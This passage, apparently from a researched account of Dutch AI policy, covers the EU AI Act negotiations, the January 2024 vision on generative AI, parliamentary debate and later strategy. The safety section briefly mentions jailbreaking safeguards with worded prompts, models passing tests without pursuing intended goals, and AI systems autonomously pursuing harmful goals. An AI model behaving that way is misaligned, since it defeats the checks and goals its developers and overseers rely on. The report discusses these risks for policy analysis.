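The cabinet also acted on two other requests from VVD and D66 MPs. It supported the European Parliament's plan to classify the recommendation algorithms of the largest online platforms as high-risk, and it raised with the Spanish presidency the idea of compulsory watermarks on AI-generated text and images where the AI had used copyrighted sources.

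General-purpose AI was the newest subject, and the cabinet's position on it had developed quickly. In August 2023 officials held a round table with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The companies compared the model to a hammer and argued that the risk lay mainly in how it was applied. The cabinet partly agreed, but it thought some complex systems were risky in any context, for example because they could help spread disinformation or write harmful code. It wanted requirements for these systems in the Act itself.

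### Example: a chatbot that screens job applicants

An example best shows the difference between the Council's and the Parliament's texts. Suppose an employer pastes a hundred CVs into an ordinary chatbot, without retraining or altering it, and asks it to pick the ten best candidates. Recruitment is a high-risk area, but the chatbot's developer designed it for general use.

Under the Parliament's text, the developer of the foundation model behind the chatbot (as GPT-4 was behind ChatGPT) had to meet certain requirements, such as limiting risks and managing data. But the employer would become the provider of a new high-risk system only if it made a substantial technical change to the chatbot. Because it had made none, nobody would have to meet the high-risk requirements for the screening itself, such as human oversight or a check for bias in this use. The cabinet called this a gap that the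 final law should close.

The Council's text covered the case in two ways. First, if people could use the chatbot for high-risk purposes, its maker would have to meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. The Commission would work out the details later. Second, the employer would become a high-risk provider because it had changed the chatbot's purpose, even though the software was the same. The maker would have to give the employer the information and help needed to comply.

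This solution had a weakness. The cabinet explained in June 2023, in another *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), that the maker could avoid the solution's requirements by expressly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions. The maker had to do so in good faith, could not rely on the exclusion if it had reason to expect misuse, and had to act against any misuse it discovered. Even so, an employer that ignored the instructions could become responsible for a system it had not built and could not inspect.

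### The dispute over foundation models in November 2023

The cabinet preferred the Council's focus on what a system can do, and thought the Parliament's definition of foundation models depended too much on current technology. It did not commit itself to joining the countries that opposed rules for the models themselves, though the PVV asked it in October to follow Germany, which had circulated a paper on the subject. The cabinet wanted requirements for the riskier systems "or possibly the underlying models", and listed compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct, external audits and checks by regulators as options.

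The dispute became public on 19 November, when Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) described a joint paper by the three countries. They proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, at first without sanctions. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reported that developers would publish technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, and that the Act would regulate general-purpose systems and their uses rather than the models themselves.

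Two days later Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2023), in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat en de Staatssecretaris*, wrote only that the Dutch position was "unchanged" and that negotiating positions were confidential. D66 and the Socialist Party then asked about the three countries' proposal. The cabinet gave a much clearer answer on 1 December, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023). It said that foundation models can carry inherent risks and that the Act should impose proportionate obligations on their providers. All providers should be transparent towards developers who build on their models. Providers of the larger and more complex models should preferably also have to analyse and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public safety and human rights. The cabinet wanted strong European supervision and considered codes of practice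 alone insufficient, though they could spell out legal requirements if regulators could enforce them.

The public record therefore shows that the cabinet did not share the position of France, Germany and Italy. Its view of codes had become firmer since October. The record does not show how hard Dutch diplomats pressed the point in private. On the day of the answer, the member states' ambassadors were due to look for a compromise, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

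### Dutch aims and the final law

The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Council adopted the Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in May 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August, a month after Rutte left office.

| Dutch aim | Final law of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Narrower exceptions for real-time facial recognition by the police | Threats to life must be imminent; no exception for health; a fixed list of crimes that also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years |
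| Crime prediction as high-risk, without a full ban | Ban on predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits; other listed systems are high-risk |
| Telling people about high-risk AI in decisions on them | Required of companies and public bodies |
| A limited human rights assessment by users | Required of public bodies and some private organisations |
| Recommendation algorithms of the largest platforms as high-risk | Not included |
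| Binding rules for foundation models | Transparency rules for general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones; risk assessment and mitigation for models with systemic risk |
| Room for several national regulators | Included |

The law comes close to the Dutch position on many points, but this is weak evidence of Dutch influence. The Parliament had asked for a complete ban on real-time facial recognition by the police, so any compromise was likely to narrow the Council's exceptions. The Parliament had also proposed the duty to inform people and direct rules for foundation models. The Netherlands' clearest disappointment was on recommendation algorithms, where it did not succeed despite the Parliament's support.

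The final law also closes the gap in the chatbot example, largely as the Council had proposed. An employer that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, even if it makes no technical change. The weakness remains, because the original maker does not have to help the employer if it has clearly ruled out such use.

### National supervision and the "omnibus" talks

The Netherlands began to build up its supervision of AI before the Act was final. In January 2023 the Dutch Data Protection Authority started a directorate to coordinate algorithm supervision, which tracks risks across sectors and brings regulators together. The cabinet did not want this authority to supervise everything, arguing that judging an AI system that ranks hospital patients by urgency, for instance, takes medical as well as technical knowledge.

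In November 2024, under the cabinet that succeeded Rutte's, the Data Protection Authority and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure recommended that existing product regulators supervise AI in the products they already oversee, and that the Data Protection Authority take on most of the other high-risk areas. The regulators' formal powers depend on a Dutch implementing law, which the third Rutte cabinet had already anticipated in 2021.

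In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the Act through an "omnibus", a single law that amends existing rules. It would, among other things, postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. The BBB, a party with roots in farmers' protests, asked the Dutch cabinet to support the plan fully and argue for a longer postponement. The cabinet backed simplification but rejected further delay, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Cabinet supports Digital Omnibus, but puts the brakes on postponing AI Act* (2025). It argued that delay would leave companies uncertain and citizens less well protected. In 2021 the Dutch had worried that the Act would give countries too little time to prepare.

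The resistance had only partly succeeded by March 2026. In the cabinet's *Naderend Raadscompromis Omnibus AI* (2026), Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy, was positive about the compromise emerging in the Council. It would probably no longer tie the start of the high-risk rules to a decision by the Commission, and would keep a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to drop. Organisations could process sensitive personal data to detect bias only if this was strictly necessary. The cabinet still wanted a shorter delay for systems in the listed high-risk areas, such as recruitment and benefits, but too few member states supported this.

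## The January 2024 vision on generative AI

ChatGPT turned generative AI into an everyday product while the AI Act was still being negotiated. The Dutch government estimated that more than 1.5 million people in the Netherlands were using such tools. In April 2023 the House adopted, by a large majority, a motion by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz and Queeny Rajkowski that called for an integrated vision on new AI products. Dekker-Abdulaziz had raised a broader subject in January, an up-to-date strategy for AI as a whole.

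### Consultation and publication

The government began its consultations in May 2023. Between June and November, officials held sessions for sectors such as healthcare, mobility and public administration. ECP, which ran the AI Coalition's secretariat, organised separate meetings on ethical dilemmas with the media, higher education, healthcare and the police. The coalition also helped organise sessions with residents. A sounding board included the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the trade union federation FNV and the employers' federation VNO-NCW. The Ministry of the Interior also commissioned a study from the Rathenau Institute, which published it in December.

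On 6 September 2023, cabinet members discussed generative AI at the Catshuis, the prime minister's official residence. They considered how the Netherlands could become a responsible testing ground, and saw a particular role for the country in military AI. It had hosted an international summit on that subject in The Hague in February. The session is the vision's closest link to Rutte, but the published account does not record who said what.

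A caretaker cabinet published the vision on 18 January 2024. Three of its members presented it: Alexandra van Huffelen, Micky Adriaansens and Robbert Dijkgraaf, the minister of education, culture and science. In the Dutch government's press release, Van Huffelen said that the country should not leave its socioeconomic security "exclusively in the hands of major tech companies". Adriaansens wanted Europe to catch up with Asia and the United States, and Dijkgraaf wanted it to develop and keep AI talent.

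Van Huffelen also cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect up to 60% of jobs in developed economies. The cabinet later explained that just over half of these jobs contain tasks that people will probably be unwilling or unable to automate.

### Four principles and six lines of action

*The government-wide vision on Generative AI of the Netherlands* set out four principles: generative AI should be safe, be equitable, serve human welfare and autonomy, and contribute to sustainability and prosperity.

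Under equity, the government wanted a short leaflet for each model with its technical details and limitations, regular tests for bias, and fair pay for the people who label training data. Under welfare and autonomy, it warned that replacing human contact with AI can cause loneliness, and that far-reaching automation can make work less meaningful.

The fourth principle combines aims that can conflict. The government hoped generative AI would raise productivity and relieve staff shortages, but promised not to use it if it caused great harm to people and the planet. The government would have struggled to apply that test because, as it acknowledged, there was no standard method for measuring AI's effect on the climate.

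The table gives one action for each of the six lines. The last column shows each action's status on 27 June 2024, when Van Huffelen answered MPs' questions in a written exchange published by the Tweede Kamer.

| Line of action | Example | Status in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborate | Explore joining ALT-EDIC, a European consortium for language technology | The Netherlands had joined |
| Monitor developments | Ask the Social and Economic Council about AI's effects on work | Advice expected in early 2025 |
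| Shape and apply laws | Prepare the country for the AI Act | Dutch implementing law expected in parliament in 2025 |
| Increase knowledge and skills | Write a guide to generative AI for public bodies | Expected after the summer |
| Innovate | Have a government "AI validation team" build public tools, for example to detect bias | At work, but with no power over developers |
| Supervise and enforce | Press for the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest platforms, to cover AI applications | Cabinet thought the law could already apply to some of them |

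### Misuse, incidents and systemic risks

SAPAI had mostly attributed the dangers of AI to bad intentions or to poor data and design. The vision covers these too, but under the principle of safety the government went further and divided the risks into misuse, incidents and systemic risks.

People could already deliberately misuse generative models to produce disinformation, phishing emails and deepfakes, and could get around the built-in safeguards with carefully worded prompts (jailbreaking). The government warned that future models could make automated cyberattacks possible and help people create dangerous viruses or chemicals. It noted that the biotechnology for such an attack already existed, but that advice from a model could make it accessible to more people.

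An incident can happen without a malicious user. A model might produce a wrong result in a crucial process, or an AI system might "more or less autonomously pursue goals in ways that cause harm". The Dutch government explained this concern by writing that modern models are black boxes, so people cannot predict when one will behave in an undesirable way or verify that it has correctly taken on the objectives they gave it.

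A developer can reward a model for good answers during training and test it afterwards, but good test answers do not prove that the model is pursuing the intended goal. The government expected this to become a bigger problem once models act and make decisions independently. Researchers call it the alignment problem, which Rajkowski had raised in the House a year earlier. Its inclusion is the clearest difference between the vision's treatment of risk and SAPAI's.

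The government proposed modest remedies. It would encourage research into transparent models and argue through organisations such as the OECD and the United Nations for international rules on safety and interpretability.

Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, even when each system works as intended. The government's examples were growing inequality, rapid changes in the labour market, and shifts in economic and military power. It thought targeted measures could do little about such diffuse effects, and promised research and monitoring so that they would not simply "befall us", as it said had happened with social media. The AI Act uses the same term more narrowly, for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and its rules for those models were not meant to address effects such as rising inequality.

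### Growth figures and artificial general intelligence

The government expected generative AI to become much more capable. Citing the research group Epoch AI, it reported that the computing power used to train generative models was growing fourfold each year, while algorithmic efficiency was improving by a factor of 2.5, meaning that developers needed 2.5 times less computing power each year to get the same result. Multiplied together, these gains are equivalent to ten times more computing power after one year and a hundred times more after two. Ten times more computing power does not make a model ten times as capable, but the government concluded that developers could train a better one "simply by using more AI chips and more data".

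The vision defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains, including reasoning, planning and learning. According to the vision, there was no scientific consensus that AGI already existed, but major powers and technology companies were certainly investing heavily in advanced AI. Dutch and other European companies were not actively involved because they lacked the resources to compete. The passage does not estimate when AGI might arrive or set out a plan for its arrival, a striking omission given growth figures of this size.

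### Audits and model weights

The most specific safety proposals are in a table of actions, under the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Netherlands would argue internationally for audits of advanced models before their release, and for rules on making the weights of large models available. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who has them can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, such as those against racism or illegal use. The government wanted international action because the Netherlands cannot regulate unsafe AI development in other countries by itself.

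The wording on weights confused NSC, a new centrist party, which took it as a plea to make the weights of the most advanced models available. That could make misuse easier, and the cabinet's reply did not correct the misreading. The cabinet was clearer that public bodies should choose open-source AI when making purchases, unless this makes a system too unsafe or too easy to misuse. That depends on how robust the safeguards are and where the body wants to use the system.

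Van Huffelen could report some progress on audits. At the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, several large AI companies had promised access to their next models before release, and some had since given it to national AI safety institutes. The promise came before the vision, so it is weak evidence of Dutch influence.

### Funded and exploratory actions

The *Cover letter for the (government-wide) vision on generative AI* (2024) distinguished between actions the Dutch government could pay for and ideas it was only exploring. As a caretaker cabinet, the government had little choice but to leave decisions about those ideas, and the money for them, to the next government.

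The funded actions included the validation team and the guide for public bodies. The largest sums in the press release, for AiNed and GPT-NL, came from earlier decisions, and €44 million of the AiNed money was still conditional in June 2024.

One of the exploratory ideas was an AI advisory body "at the highest level", also called a Rapid Response Team. This was in line with another motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski, which the House had adopted in October 2023. It was a partial change of course for the cabinet, which had rejected the WRR's coordination centre, although the new body would advise on developments and not coordinate ministries.

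In June 2024 three ministries were still discussing the idea with experts. Van Huffelen told MPs that the body would have no power to intervene, and that its legal form depended partly on whether it would advise the cabinet or the government more broadly. The cabinet left office five days later without setting up the body. It is unclear what happened to the plan after that.

The government was also considering a secure national test facility for responsible AI. The June answers contain no decision on it, though they mention a possible facility that would give companies, especially smaller ones, easier access to computing power. The AI factory in Groningen fits that description. It is less clear whether the original test facility went ahead.

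At least one exploratory action produced a quick result, with the Netherlands joining ALT-EDIC within months. The cabinet had promised parliament a progress report on the whole vision by the end of 2024, and that task passed to the next cabinet.

### Applying the AI Act "immediately"

On the day of publication, Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch to use Europe's AI Act 'immediately,' invest $222 million in sector*, that the government would begin adhering to the essence of the Act at once. The article quotes the Dutch document as saying that "the act is immediately effective as law in the Netherlands". In the government's English version, however, the Act "will have direct effect" and will automatically become part of Dutch law, like any EU regulation. The Dutch word *direct* can mean both "directly" and "immediately", which may explain the discrepancy.

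Thomas van Oortmerssen, a spokesperson for the Ministry of the Interior, defended starting early. He told Sterling that the government wanted to deal with what it already knew "instead of waiting for final answers", and that businesses would benefit from clarity.

The promise was not binding. In January 2024 the EU had not yet adopted the AI Act, so no regulator could enforce it and no company had to change its products. The Dutch government listed waiting periods ranging from six months for the bans to 36 months for some high-risk systems. It planned to start preparing companies and public bodies that year, mainly through information and guidance.

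### Rules for civil servants

Central government already had its own rules for generative AI, which the cabinet had sent to parliament in December 2023 as a "provisional position". The rules distinguish between tools the government has a contract for and tools that technology companies offer to the public, often online.

The cabinet considered that generative AI tools used without a contract generally did not demonstrably comply with privacy and copyright law. It therefore barred civil servants, and anyone working on their behalf, from using these tools where there was a risk of breaking the law, unless both the provider and the user could show that they complied. Although the government maintained that it was regulating the technology rather than prohibiting it, the rule came close to a ban on free chatbots, because a civil servant can hardly prove how an American company collected its training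 data.

Even with a contracted tool, an organisation first had to assess the risks each use posed to personal data and fundamental rights, and then ask its chief information officer and data protection officer for advice.

The BBB asked to see the guidelines that civil servants followed in practice. Van Huffelen referred to the provisional position and added that several ministries were writing their own rules and that a government-wide guide would follow. In April 2025 the next cabinet replaced the provisional position with a more permissive one, which covers all levels of government and allows public bodies to use generative AI if they meet certain conditions.

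Ministries had agreed to list at least all their high-risk algorithms in the public algorithm register by 2025, but in June 2024 the Ministry of the Interior was still studying whether to require registration by law. The Socialist Party asked how the government could use generative AI to detect fraud, a sensitive subject after the childcare benefits scandal. The cabinet replied that the vision did not mention this use and that any AI used to detect fraud would have to comply with the law.

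### Criticism from parliament

Eight parties submitted questions in February 2024 and waited more than four months for answers. GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the green and labour parties, thought the vision did not choose clearly between the opportunities and the risks. It wanted far-reaching regulation before the country made full use of generative AI.

It also pointed to a passage where the government had asked, but not answered, who is responsible for a model's harmful output: the developer of the model, the developer of the application, the organisation that introduces it or the user. The cabinet now answered that responsibility should lie with the party able to bear it, and referred to the duties that the AI Act gives each party.

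GroenLinks-PvdA found the passage on AGI too vague and asked whether there would be a strategy. The cabinet said it would monitor developments and again pointed to the AI Act. If a model showed signs of AGI, its risks could count as systemic risks under the Act, and the provider would have to identify and reduce them. This approach relies heavily on the provider and begins only once the signs are visible.

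NSC warned that people could lose control of the technology, with consequences ranging from social disruption to a threat to human existence. The pro-European party Volt thought the vision paid too little attention to existential risk and asked the cabinet to add it.

The cabinet did not change the vision, but its reply in the Tweede Kamer exchange was more explicit than anything in the original. The cabinet acknowledged that AI systems pose long-term threats and cited a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which, by its account, a majority put the chance of human extinction above 5%. It argued that present and future risks often call for the same measures, such as research into safer and more transparent models, international agreements and monitoring of what AI systems can do.

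This argument has some merit, since a reliable way to check a model's goals would help with both. But the cabinet also noted that the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for defence or only for research, and a dangerous system could well appear there first.

NSC doubted the government's suggestion that higher productivity could bring more leisure, and called it close to a "paper reality". The cabinet conceded that higher productivity does not automatically improve people's lives. It cited a study showing that working weeks had shortened over the long term, but added that people should work more hours where possible because of labour shortages.

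Several parties asked about copyright. In the vision, the government had seen a "realistic possibility" that developers were infringing it. The cabinet replied that an existing exception for text and data mining probably covers the training of AI models, as long as the developer has lawful access to a work and the rights holder has not expressly reserved its use. Such a reservation does not affect earlier training. The cabinet left the final interpretation to the European Court of Justice.

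### The Rathenau Institute's study

The government had asked the Rathenau Institute to identify the opportunities and risks of generative AI, evaluate existing policy and suggest courses of action. The institute warned that generative AI systems might infer highly personal information, such as a user's mood, from conversations, and that they affect people's cognitive and social development. The government included both points in the vision. It proposed to counter manipulation through "digital resilience" and enforcement of existing EU rules.

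Volt and Van Huffelen disagreed about what the institute had concluded. Volt said the study showed that current policy did too little about discrimination, competition, working conditions, security and disinformation. Van Huffelen objected that the institute had only called this a "real possibility" and had asked the government and politicians to check where policy needed tightening. She was right about the wording, but the institute also wrote in the same passage that action was needed.

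Much of her answer consisted of measures already in place or under way. The cabinet had not yet proposed any extra measures on competition, because the market was still young and new EU laws had barely begun to apply.

### The international AI strategy of July 2026

NSC had also asked for a risk-based international AI strategy, similar to the Dutch international cyber strategy, because the most important AI development takes place abroad. Van Huffelen listed the talks the Netherlands was taking part in but did not promise a strategy.

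A later cabinet published one in July 2026. Berendsen, the minister of foreign affairs, presented it with Sjoerdsma, the minister for foreign trade and development cooperation, and Willemijn Aerdts. Its three lines of action are diplomacy in Brussels and worldwide, new coalitions and partnerships, and stronger European AI capacity and infrastructure.

Many of the ideas come from the 2024 vision, including cooperation with like-minded countries, protection against misuse and disinformation, and less dependence on a few non-European providers. Security is now more prominent. The Dutch government's announcement opens with geopolitics and refers to hostile states and defence innovation, whereas the vision gave more space to rights, work and welfare. The announcement does not mention audits before release, model weights or AI systems that pursue harmful goals.
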